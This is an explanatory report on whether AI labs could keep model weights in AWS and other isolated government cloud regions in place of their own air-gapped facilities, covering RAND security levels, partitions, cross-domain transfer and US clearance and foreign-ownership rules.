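# Isolated government cloud regions as an alternative to on-premises air gaps

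## Government cloud regions, air gaps and what a lab needs to protect

A government cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company runs for public agencies, separately from those that serve its other customers. Amazon and Microsoft both run several grades of these regions in the United States. The strictest grade, the classified region, holds Secret or Top Secret data, has no connection to the public internet, and relies on staff with security clearances.

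These regions exist for intelligence agencies and the military, but they are also relevant to AI security. A company that trains frontier AI models (a lab, for short) has to keep some very valuable files away from foreign intelligence services. It could design, build and staff its own facility with no outside connections, or it might rent space from a cloud company that already operates something similar.

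### Why the weights are worth stealing

The files a lab needs to protect are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, singled them out because nearly everything that goes into developing a model ends up in them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of these costs, but still needs chips to run the model and its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and restrictions on use, since those work only while the model runs on the lab's own service.

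Encryption protects model weights while they are on a disk or moving between buildings, because an encrypted copy is useless without the key. But in practice, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An accelerator (the specialized chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic) produces each fragment of an answer by multiplying its input by the weights, and the result is correct only if it uses their true values. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. The decrypted weights therefore stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the model runs, which on a public service is around the clock. During that time, a hacker or an employee of the company that owns the hardware may be able to read them with enough control over the machine.

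Confidential computing narrows this opening by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and confines the decrypted data to a protected zone. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step, but in mid-2024 RAND still considered it at an early stage and not ready for production.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on the attacker it expects, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research ideas, reprints the attacker definitions in full. The figures below are upper limits for a single operation.

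| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
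| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

The distance between SL4 and SL5 matters most for a frontier lab. By RAND's estimate, the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while only a handful of operations are of the SL5 type. A lab can only guess whether foreign governments rank model weights high enough to be among those few targets. The definition of SL5 is also less firm than those of the lower levels, since one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts its attacker, whereas a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" do so.

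RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as information for security teams and said it did not intend to write a complete standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since attempted to write one for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

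### What a lab must supply for its own air gap

For SL5, RAND wants the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. A public chatbot has to answer requests that arrive over the internet, and RAND conceded that serving customers at SL5 would take more research and development. Complete isolation therefore suits training, storage and internal research far better than it suits serving customers, which is a lab's main business.

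An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The term needs to be qualified by which networks are excluded, because a Secret military system may have no route to the internet and still exchange traffic all day with other Secret systems across the country.

An organization that runs its own air gap has to provide at least the following:

- A building with guards and supervised entry. At the highest grades it also needs shielding, because computers leak radio and other signals from which an eavesdropper can reconstruct data.
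- An internal network that works alone. Login servers, software updates and security monitoring usually depend on outside services, so the organization must run its own versions of them.
- Staff who have passed vetting to government standards, in sufficient numbers to cover every shift.
- Checks on hardware before it enters and while it is in service. RAND's SL5 list includes strict limits on who may supply equipment, and routine device inspections.
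- A controlled way to move data in and out. Code, training data and security patches have to enter, and results have to leave.

Data transfer is the weak point of any air gap, since every approved path is also a possible path for an attacker. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the 38 attack methods it catalogs. The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because they take up terabytes, and a single terabyte needs about three months to cross a link that the hardware limits to one megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

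Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organizations that may eventually need this level of protection to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, because each can take years. They add that organizations may be unable to carry out some of the measures without government help. The long preparation time is the main reason to consider renting an isolated government cloud region instead.

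### From the commercial region to the Top Secret region

AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud company) defines a region as a physical location where it clusters its data centers. A tenant is one customer's separated share of the service. The control plane is the provider's software that creates, configures and grants access to customers' machines and storage. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer starts a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical computer with room on it, connects it to the network, prepares storage, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules. An attacker with command of it can do all these things too, so for each kind of region it matters how far one control plane reaches.

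In an ordinary commercial region, little besides software separates the tenants. Under the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), such a region can hold military data only at Impact Level 2, which covers public information and some other low-sensitivity data. Agencies, companies and private individuals may share the environment, and they reach it over the internet. Commercial regions also share management systems. According to btw.media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*, a trade-press account of AWS's guidance, the control planes for identity and account management across AWS's standard commercial regions run in a single region, often US-East-1.

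A government region on the internet cuts that link. AWS GovCloud, which AWS lists at Impact Levels 4 and 5 for sensitive but unclassified data, is in a separate partition. AWS's *Partitions* defines a partition as a set of regions with its own identity system, and credentials from one partition do not work in another. GovCloud also has its own buildings, and only vetted US citizens administer it. But it is not air-gapped. AWS states that the addresses through which customers give commands to GovCloud are reachable from the public internet, although only GovCloud customers can use them. A stolen GovCloud password is therefore dangerous from anywhere in the world, which it would not be behind a real air gap. Billing and usage reports also run through an ordinary AWS account that the customer must keep alongside the government one.

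A Secret cloud region has no connection to the internet. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's level for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which draws on an earlier edition of DISA's guide, an IL6 service needs dedicated infrastructure inside facilities approved for classified work. Its processing, storage and management systems form a closed environment that may connect only to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret traffic. Within that environment, federal agencies can share hardware if software separates them, but tenants from outside the federal government need physically separate equipment. Microsoft advertises that its Secret regions use the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud, so customers don't have to learn a new system, but a design flaw in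 one could also be present in the other.

DISA's guide stops at Secret, so it doesn't cover the Top Secret region. AWS claims "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret region, with round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. "Complete" needs qualifying, because customers reach the region over dedicated lines from their own networks, and they include the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and private industry. Each customer also still shares the provider's staff, software and hardware with other cleared tenants.

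Two intelligence directives govern systems at this level. *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2024 text of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, requires a government official to formally accept a defined level of risk for each system an intelligence agency operates. ICD 705 sets the standard for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where people may handle the most sensitive intelligence.

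The official who approves a government cloud region accepts risk on behalf of the agency, not the lab. ICD 503 makes the agency's ability to perform its mission the principal goal of that process. An official could therefore reasonably approve a region where losing one commercial tenant's files would badly hurt the tenant but do little harm to the agency.

### Which layers the provider secures

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement called shared responsibility. Broadly, the provider secures what the customer cannot control, which AWS describes as the hardware, software, networking and facilities that run its services. The customer secures its own programs and its users' accounts and permissions, and decides who may open which file.

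The customer's share of the security work depends on the service. A customer who rents bare computing power must meet many security requirements within its own system, while a customer who rents a finished application inherits most of its compliance from the provider. DISA publishes a second rulebook for the customer's side, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025). Approval takes two steps. DISA first authorizes the provider's service, and then an official on the customer's side reviews the evidence and either accepts the service's risks for that particular use or asks for extra safeguards.

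When one company runs its application on another company's cloud, DISA treats the customer as inheriting the provider's security posture, including any failure to comply. A lab that moved its weights into a rented region would therefore get the provider's guards, fences and staff clearances, along with any weakness in its login system.

Control over weights in use is split between the lab and the cloud provider. The lab decides which program loads the weights and which of its employees may run it, but the decrypted weights are in memory on the provider's machine. Good permissions on the lab's side do not stop a provider insider, meaning someone at the cloud company with physical or administrative access to the machines customers use.

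### Three questions for a lab

A lab considering a rented region instead of its own building needs to check whether it is eligible, because access to classified space comes with government work. DISA notes that even a cloud provider cannot obtain IL6 authorization until a contract allows the government to clear the facility, unless earlier contracts have already put its service in a cleared one. A lab that only wants to protect its own property may have no such contract.

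The lab then has to ask which threats the isolation keeps out. Having no internet route stops a remote attacker with a stolen password, but it does much less against tampered hardware in a delivery or someone who already works in the building.

A lab that runs its own facility has to trust its employees and suppliers. If it rents a government cloud region instead, it also has to trust the provider's administrators, the engineers who write the control plane, and whoever guards the keys to the login system.

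## How Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions are isolated

Amazon's classified regions began with a CIA contract, which AWS signed in 2013 for a reported $600 million, according to Rama in *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks*. AWS then built essentially a copy of its public cloud inside a secured site that only the intelligence agencies could use. This region opened in 2014 as Top Secret-East, and AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

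A Secret Region followed in 2017. The intelligence agencies could use it under their existing Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract. AWS also opened it to other parts of the government with their own contracts and access to a Secret-level network. AWS later added a second region at each level.

| Region | Opened | Highest classification | What AWS has revealed about the location |
|---|---|---|---|
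| Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret | Northern Virginia |
| Secret Region | 2017 | Secret | Ohio, from a label in AWS's code |
| Top Secret-West | 2021 | Top Secret | More than 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East |
| Secret-West | October 2025 | Secret | Western United States |

The second regions exist mainly for backup and speed. AWS (2025) advertised Secret-West as a way to spread work across two distant sites and put machines closer to users in the west. In AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the US Army's chief information officer welcomed the region as a backup site for combat software. For a lab, a second copy of its model weights would protect against a fire or power failure but also give a thief another place to steal them from.

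### Buildings and network lines

AWS divides its classified regions into Availability Zones, as it does its commercial ones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own backup power and networking, and the zones are in separate buildings.

AWS (2024) says it bars customers' hardware from its data centers for security reasons, so customers can only rent machines in these buildings. A lab therefore could not install accelerators it had bought and inspected itself, and would have to rely on AWS for the supplier limits and device inspections on RAND's SL5 list.

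AWS's public descriptions omit most of what a security reviewer would want to know about the buildings, including how AWS guards the sites, whether it shields the rooms against leaking radio signals, and how many tenants share a building. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* reported that AWS would not disclose Top Secret-West's location beyond its distance from Virginia. This secrecy makes the site harder to attack, but it also prevents a lab without clearance from judging the protection before it signs a contract.

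AWS connects customers to the Secret region, as it does to the Top Secret one, over a private line service called Direct Connect. The other end of the line is in a building that AWS does not control. An intruder who takes over a computer there is on a network that leads to the region, and the guards at AWS's data center cannot stop him.

### Separate accounts, addresses and keys

AWS also uses software to separate the classified regions from its other regions, by means of partitions. Each partition is a group of regions with its own identity system. AWS's documentation for programmers lists seven partitions. Three cover the commercial regions, China and GovCloud, and the other four have names beginning with "aws-iso". The aws-iso partition contains an eastern and a western US region, and aws-iso-b contains a single US region labeled "Ohio".

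AWS's list of partitions comes from a version of its programming tools that it has since retired. The list omits Secret-West and does not give the classification of any partition. In a public bug report, Red Hat, which adapts its software for these regions, calls the aws-iso-b region "SC2S" and the western aws-iso region "TC2S". These appear to be the Secret and Top Secret versions of the C2S name. If so, Secret and Top Secret are in separate partitions, and a stolen password for one would not work in the other.

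Partitions also prevent some accidents. AWS lets customers automatically copy stored files between regions, or link private networks in two regions, only if both regions are in the same partition, so a lab employee could not send model weights from a classified region to a commercial one by choosing the wrong setting. Isolation from the internet limits the damage from other mistakes. Days before the Secret Region opened in 2017, as Rama noted, a report revealed that the Defense Department had left nearly ten years of internet surveillance data in an unsecured Amazon storage folder. The same mistake in a classified region would still be serious, but it would expose the files only to other people on the classified network.

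The "aws-iso" partitions also use different domain name endings from the commercial regions, so a program written for the commercial cloud needs different settings to find its services in a classified region.

AWS has published much less about the certificates and keys behind these logins. A certificate is a digital document that proves a server's identity, and a signing key is a secret number used to sign login tokens so that services accept them as genuine. A region without internet access needs its own way to check both. AWS does not disclose on its public pages where it generates the signing keys for a classified partition, or whether anyone outside the region ever holds a copy. A lab should ask about this before anything else in the login system, because separate passwords offer little protection against someone who can produce valid tokens.

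### The people who run the regions

Amazon's job advertisements contain the most detailed public account of who operates the classified regions. Amazon calls a group of these regions an Amazon Dedicated Cloud, which the advertisement *Systems Development Engineer, AWS Cross Domain Services* defines as a collection of regions for a customer with specific security requirements. The advertised jobs require a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence and a polygraph test. Several also require a clearance for each agency whose systems the employee works on.

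These employees have considerable power over the machines. Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* describes a team, launched in April 2024, that replaces login credentials, maintains the host computers and deploys software. Its members work in secure facilities, even when on call. The minimum technical experience is one year with Unix-type systems, so some members may be fairly junior, but all must hold the same clearance.

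A separate team looks after the equipment that moves data between classification levels. Amazon says it has about ten engineers, who share a round-the-clock rota. Because the team is so small, a foreign intelligence service has few people to recruit. But each member probably has wide access, and a lab would have no say in hiring them.

### What accreditation covers

Government officials must approve a classified region before it can hold any data. AWS lists two sets of rules for its Top Secret cloud: ICD 503, the intelligence directive on accepting risk, and a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Secret cloud also needs approval at Impact Level 6, which Amazon describes as a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA).

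Approval applies to individual services as well as to the region. AWS keeps a separate list of services with IL6 authorization in the Secret cloud, and a customer who designs a system around an unlisted service may have to redesign it. The evidence behind each approval is not public, so an outsider can learn that an official accepted the remaining risks but not what those risks were.

### How a software update reaches a classified region

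Cloud software changes constantly, and most of Amazon's engineers work outside the classified regions. An update therefore has to cross the boundary. Amazon hasn't published the whole process, but its job advertisements and its white paper suggest roughly the following order:

1. A team in the commercial business writes the new code, then builds and tests it.
2. The finished package passes through a cross-domain system, which controls movement of data between networks of different classification. In Amazon's *Software Development Engineer, AWS Cross Domain Services*, the company states that connection with some regions "is channeled through specialized cross domain solutions".
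3. Cleared engineers install the update inside the region. In Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*, their work on AI services runs from ordering the hardware to deploying the software.
4. The same engineers watch the logs and investigate any failure. The commercial team can advise them, but people without clearance cannot simply log in and look.

Step 2 is partly an inference. AWS's transfer service for customers accepts compiled code (programs already translated into machine instructions), but the company has not confirmed that its own updates take the same route. AWS also hasn't said publicly whether anyone inside the region reviews the source code or rebuilds the program from it.

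In an advertisement for its deployment team, AWS calls the current process complex and says it aims for full automation, with "zero-touch" deployments. Automation would bring patches in sooner and reduce the number of employees who handle each one, but it would also leave fewer people who might notice that a package looks wrong.

An attacker could exploit this delivery route by tampering with the code in Amazon's commercial business and waiting for Amazon to install it in the region. Scanning may catch known malware, but it is unlikely to find a subtle flaw deliberately planted in a large program. The attacker would still have to get the model weights out. If the update path carries data only inward, he would need a second route, such as an employee with a disk or an approved outbound transfer. Without one, he could still do damage, for example by deleting the weights or altering how the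 model behaves.

### How a customer's file crosses the boundary

Customers face the same problem when they need to bring in their own data, so AWS sells a service called Diode. The customer uploads the file to Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, on the less classified side, then requests the transfer through Diode's programming interface. Diode delivers the file to the cloud on the other side.

AWS's white paper describes two kinds of equipment that can carry such a transfer. A one-way device often uses a single strand of fiber-optic cable, with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back along the fiber, whatever software an attacker controls. A data guard allows traffic in both directions and checks every message against a set of rules. It is typically one hardened server with a separate network card for each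 side. The name Diode suggests a one-way device, though AWS gives few details of the service's internal design.

Cross-domain systems also scan for viruses, record each transfer and examine the contents of files. They are designed to block anything suspicious or unfamiliar. Model weights would be hard to inspect this way because they consist of billions of numbers. A guard can check that the file has the right format, but that check reveals little about what the numbers do.

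DISA, a Defense Department agency, recently received approval to use the AWS service to transfer software between an unclassified development environment at Impact Level 5 and a classified one at Impact Level 6, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025). DISA's users had often burned CDs and carried them across by hand.

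A lab may not be allowed to use Diode for its own purposes. As of December 2020, AWS limited the service to supporting the US government, so companies could use it only to send data or services to the government. Under that rule, a lab could deliver a model for an agency to use, but could not move weights into a classified region just to keep them safe. The rule may have changed since. AWS now marks the web version of the paper, including *Sample Architectures*, as for historical reference only.

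For a lab, moving data out of a classified region matters more than moving it in. A lab that trained a model inside the region and then wanted to sell access to the public would have to move the finished weights back to a commercial data center, where they would lose the region's protection. It would also need an approved outbound path large enough for terabytes of data, and such a path would be useful to a thief.

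AWS's paper also shows how customers can run their own cross-domain equipment. They cannot put it in an AWS data center, so traffic between two AWS regions has to pass through the customer's building for inspection before returning to AWS. The customer controls the inspection rules but needs a secure building, an expense that renting a region should have avoided.

### Why services arrive later

New AWS services usually reach the classified regions later than the commercial cloud. One example is DataSync, a tool for copying files between a customer's storage and AWS. AWS (2025) announced it for the Secret Region in May 2025, seven and a half years after the region opened.

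Part of the delay arises because a cloud service normally relies on many others. If one of them is missing from the classified region, engineers must install it there or change the design. In a job advertisement for an engineer who brings outside companies' software into classified regions, AWS lists missing features as one obstacle to deployment. The engineer also has to help companies whose products work differently without an internet connection. The job also includes "Model Parity", Amazon's term for getting AI developers' models approved and running in government regions.

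Approval takes time too. An official may have to review the service, and the cross-domain system may need new rules before it accepts an unfamiliar type of file. According to AWS's white paper, changing those rules can affect the system's existing approval. New hardware has to be ordered and installed, and only cleared engineers can do the work inside.

A lab would notice these delays more than most tenants would, because its researchers change their software every day and depend on many outside tools. AWS opened a version of its software marketplace in the Secret Region, with 170 products from 30 vendors, but this is a small selection for an organization used to downloading whatever it needs.

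Delays also affect security. When a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw in a widely used program, attackers can study the fix to learn how the flaw works. A region that receives the fix later stays vulnerable for longer. Its isolation gives it some protection in the meantime, since an attacker has to reach a vulnerable machine to exploit it.

### What still comes from the commercial company

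Even a region without any internet connection depends on the company that built it. A tenant continues to receive at least the following from Amazon:

- Code that commercial teams write, including the control plane and the software that separates tenants from each other.
- Hardware that Amazon selects, orders and installs. Its advertisements put this work in the hands of cleared staff, but the factories and shipping companies are outside the region.
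- Staff whom Amazon recruits and pays. The government vets them, but Amazon decides which of them can access which machines.
- Design faults, which AWS's regions can share just as Microsoft's can, because AWS promotes the same tools and workflows across them.

A lab that ran its own facility would still depend on other companies for chips and software, but it could leave out much of the control plane. A cloud provider needs that software to create machines on demand, bill customers and isolate them from one another. A lab that is the only user of its facility needs far less of it, and attackers can't exploit programs that the lab has removed.

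Using a large provider's code also has advantages. Amazon can afford more security engineers than a lab can, and many customers test the same software every day. A lab that wrote its own replacements might introduce worse mistakes and take longer to find them. The case for a smaller system is therefore stronger when a lab can drop functions altogether than when it would have to rebuild them.

### How far the air gap extends

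AWS calls both its Secret and Top Secret regions "air-gapped," which is accurate with respect to the public internet.

The regions still connect to some other networks. Customers reach them from their own classified networks, and a Secret cloud may also connect to SIPRNet. Data can enter from less classified clouds through cross-domain systems, which filter it. Inside a region, software alone may separate government tenants from each other.

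RAND wants complete isolation for SL5, which is stricter than the isolation of Amazon's classified regions. If a foreign intelligence service infected a computer at another organization with access to the Secret region, it could try to reach the lab's login page from there, though it would still need a valid account or a software flaw. A lab's own isolated network would have no other organization's computers on it. The classified region keeps out most attackers, but those who remain are largely the intelligence services that SL5 is meant to stop.

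### A nuclear agency with rules of its own

Some tenants need more than the standard accreditation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, handles Restricted Data, a legal category for information about weapon design and nuclear material. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment with AWS for Restricted Data classified as Secret. It was the first cloud environment authorized to process such data across the whole organization.

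AWS had by then operated a Secret Region for more than eight years, so ordinary accreditation at that level was evidently not enough for nuclear data. NNSA didn't announce which region the environment runs in or what separates it from other tenants. It said the purpose is to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites so that they can share engineering and simulation tools. NNSA also plans to use the environment for its work under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research.

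The arrangement suggests that a tenant can add its own requirements to the region's. But NNSA is a government agency with authority over the information it protects, and it could withhold approval until it was satisfied. A lab would have to negotiate similar conditions in its contract, with much less leverage. NNSA also wanted a shared environment that many sites could reach, whereas a lab protecting its weights would want as few connections as possible.

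### Other ways to arrange an isolated cloud

Microsoft offers the closest equivalent to Amazon's regions. It announced its accreditation for Top Secret data in August 2021, seven years after Top Secret-East opened, and at the end of that year Defense One counted it as the only rival with such approval. Microsoft also offers a service for moving software from Azure Government, its region for sensitive unclassified work, to Azure Government Secret. Microsoft (2023) describes the service's content filters and a one-way path enforced by hardware, and is more specific about that hardware than AWS has been. The basic arrangement for a lab is similar, because Microsoft also owns the machines, writes the control plane and employs the people who run it.

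A different approach is to install a provider's software in the customer's own building. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of its cloud that works without a connection to Google or the internet. The customer can decide who enters the building and which other networks, if any, the system may connect to, and does not share the hardware with other customers. But the system still runs the provider's code, with its faults, and updates have to come in from outside.

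Whether this removes the provider's staff as potential insiders depends on who operates the system. If the lab's own employees do all the maintenance, they must be able to run a cloud without calling in the manufacturer. If the provider or a contractor does it, outsiders regain access to the machines, even though the lab owns the building. The operating contract may therefore matter as much as the location for protecting model weights.

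CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to AI labs, is planning a third arrangement, in which it would run its platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), the defense contractor Leidos would handle accreditation, security architecture and cyber operations, while CoreWeave would supply the software it already rents to commercial customers. Those customers include Meta and Anthropic, so the platform would be more familiar to a frontier lab than a cloud designed for general government use.

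Dividing the work between two companies could limit what either one's employees can do, but it could also leave gaps if each company assumes the other is checking something. Nobody can yet tell which will happen, because the plan was still at an early stage when the companies announced it on July 30, 2026. CoreWeave disclosed that they had not signed definitive agreements and that deployment would depend on the government's needs and budget. The intended customers are intelligence and defense agencies. The Next Web expects the classified business to be tiny compared with CoreWeave's commercial business, because the machines can only go in accredited rooms.

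## AWS Secret Cloud for Industry: who may rent classified capacity, and how much exists

On June 30, 2026, AWS opened its Secret Region, which it had operated for the government since 2017, to private companies. The new service, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry (ASCI), is available to defense contractors, research institutions and other members of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the US government lets private organizations handle classified information. ASCI is for "contractor-owned classified workloads," meaning classified programs and data that belong to a company's own system instead of an agency's. Before 2026, companies generally had to run these workloads on computers in their own buildings.

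### What a tenant gets

At the launch, Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, said each customer has "their own tenancy within the AWS Secret region," according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Amazon describes this tenancy as "physically and logically isolated," which fits the IL6 requirement that tenants from outside the federal government use separate equipment. It hasn't specified whether this means separate servers, racks or rooms. Any of these would make it harder for another tenant to reach a lab's weights, but AWS's staff would still run the machines.

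DISA approved Amazon's side of the service by giving it a provisional authorization at IL6. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared companies for the Defense Department, approves the customer's side, using the same framework for ASCI as for classified systems in contractors' own buildings. In one IL6 review, according to an older AWS post, members of the intelligence community checked 859 of Amazon's security controls before DISA approved ten more services for the Secret Region.

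Northrop Grumman, a large defense contractor, was the first company to use the service. Amazon claims that Northrop Grumman's first project would otherwise have required months of buying hardware, and that customers can set up new classified environments in days. But Northrop Grumman already had clearances and secure buildings. A lab without either would spend far longer on approvals than on setting up machines.

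The customer still needs a secure facility. AWS provides a private line from each customer's "existing secure facilities," where cleared employees log in. A lab may be able to rent such a facility. Westway Services Group, whose vice president contributed to an AWS blog post, sells contractors an alternative to building and managing their own.

Amazon is also offering a total of up to $20 million in credits over three years to help defense companies, federally funded research centers and software vendors adopt the service. That total is about a quarter of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so Amazon evidently doesn't intend the credits for frontier training runs. At launch, the service was available only in Secret-East, so a tenant that wanted a backup in Secret-West would have to wait.

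### How a company gets in

The admission rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to every company in the program, whether it keeps classified files in its own safe or in Amazon's cloud.

A company cannot apply for a clearance itself, so it first needs a sponsor. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the sponsor must be a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance. It can sponsor the company as early as the bidding stage if the company needs access to classified information to take part. A lab could therefore get a sponsor through a subcontract from a defense company, without a government contract of its own. But the government must find that the company's access serves a legitimate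 need of the US or a foreign government, and a lab's wish to protect its own property does not qualify.

DCSA then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, the finding that a company may hold classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, facility security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must each have a personal clearance, and the last two must be US citizens. The government can formally exclude some other executives from classified information so that they don't need clearances, but a lab headed by a foreign citizen could have trouble at this stage.

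A company with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to store classified material. The government gives that approval after checking that the company can safeguard the material. The storage must also serve a government requirement.

There is no reliable estimate of how long this takes, and DCSA doesn't publish a processing time. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones on a job site for people with clearances, reports that DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. AWS says that security rules often delay commercial technology by 18 to 24 months before it reaches military users. That estimate is for companies selling products to agencies, so it applies only roughly to a lab that wants to become a tenant. AWS advertises six partner firms that it says can cut the preparation from over a year to a few months.

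### Foreign investors and lenders

Before granting a clearance, the government also checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Reviewers consider factors such as the size of the foreign stake, the foreign country's record of espionage and the sensitivity of the information.

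Foreign shareholders do not automatically disqualify a lab. The rule lists several remedies, depending on how much power the shareholder has:

| Foreign shareholder's position | Possible remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
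| A right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and some other categories generally needs an extra finding that it serves the national interest |
| Effective ownership or control | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens approved by the government cast the owner's votes |

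The government considers a company's loans and sales as well as its shares, and may ask it to change a loan agreement or reduce its income from abroad. It can also require the company to physically or organizationally separate the part that does classified work. A lab could go further by setting up a subsidiary for this work, because the government reviews a parent and its subsidiary separately, though it might still require the parent to hold its own clearance.

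A cleared company must still file a new disclosure form when its foreign ties change significantly, and it must notify the government when it begins negotiating with a foreign buyer over a merger or takeover. This could be a nuisance for a lab that raises money often. If a funding round gave a foreign investor a board seat, the lab might need a new agreement with the government to keep its clearance. If it refused to negotiate one, the government would invalidate the clearance, and the lab could not win new classified contracts.

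### Clearing the staff and the system

Once the company has a facility clearance, its employees need personal ones. The government investigates each person, and the company decides who needs access for each contract. An employee can see classified information only with a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that information.

Companies must keep their clearance requests to the minimum number necessary, and the rule forbids them from building up a "cache" of cleared employees for possible later use. This would be an obstacle for a lab that wanted to clear its whole research staff before moving its weights. However, a company can request an investigation before a recruit starts work, as long as both sides have agreed to the job in writing and the recruit will start within 45 days of receiving the clearance.

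Foreign citizens can rarely get access. The government can grant one a limited access authorization in "rare circumstances," if the person has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not agreed to release to that person's country. Naturalized US citizens are eligible for ordinary clearances.

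Lastly, the government must authorize the computer system before the company can process classified information on it. The company works out how much harm a breach would do, chooses security controls to match, installs them and tests them. DCSA reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Amazon's IL6 authorization covers the underlying cloud, but DCSA must still authorize what the company builds on it.

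Unless the contract requires more, the rule bases a contractor's initial set of controls on a moderate need for confidentiality and a low need for integrity, meaning the accuracy of the data. A frontier lab would want much stronger protection for both, because attackers could steal or alter its model weights. The rule lets a company add controls, and a lab aiming for SL5 would have to add a great many.

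The company must also watch for changes that affect security, because some require a new authorization. A lab would need to agree with DCSA in advance on which changes its engineers could make without asking.

### Whether commercial weights may go there

A lab keeps its commercial weights secret, but they are not classified. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, only a government official with written authority can make an original decision to classify something, so a lab cannot classify its own weights as Secret to qualify for a Secret cloud.

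A lab could ask the government to classify its weights. A contractor that thinks its own information should be classified must send it to an interested agency and protect it as if it were classified until the agency decides. But the information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received, and if it is at least partly owned by the government, controlled by it, or produced by or for it. Weights that a lab trained with private money on public and licensed data meet neither condition.

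An unclassified file is not automatically barred from a classified system. The rule's sections on clearances, classification and computer systems contain no general ban, and the rule explains how to mark an unclassified email sent over a classified system. Amazon advertises AWS Secret Cloud for Industry for running AI models on secret documents, which would be impossible if every file involved had to be secret beforehand.

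A company gets clearance, the right to store classified material and cleared staff because the government needs it to do a job. If a lab has a contract to analyze classified documents, it can plausibly bring in its weights as a tool for that job. A lab that only wants somewhere safe to store its weights faces an obstacle, because it has no classified workload and Amazon designed ASCI for companies that have one.

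A contract would make the lab eligible to rent classified capacity, but it could also change the legal status of the weights. If an agency asks the lab to train its model further on classified reports, the new weights may contain classified information in another form, so the agency could require the lab to treat them as classified. The agency would decide this in its guidance, and the lab could challenge the decision but would have to protect the weights in the meantime. The weights would be well protected, but the lab couldn't put them back into its public chatbot, and its foreign researchers couldn't work on them.

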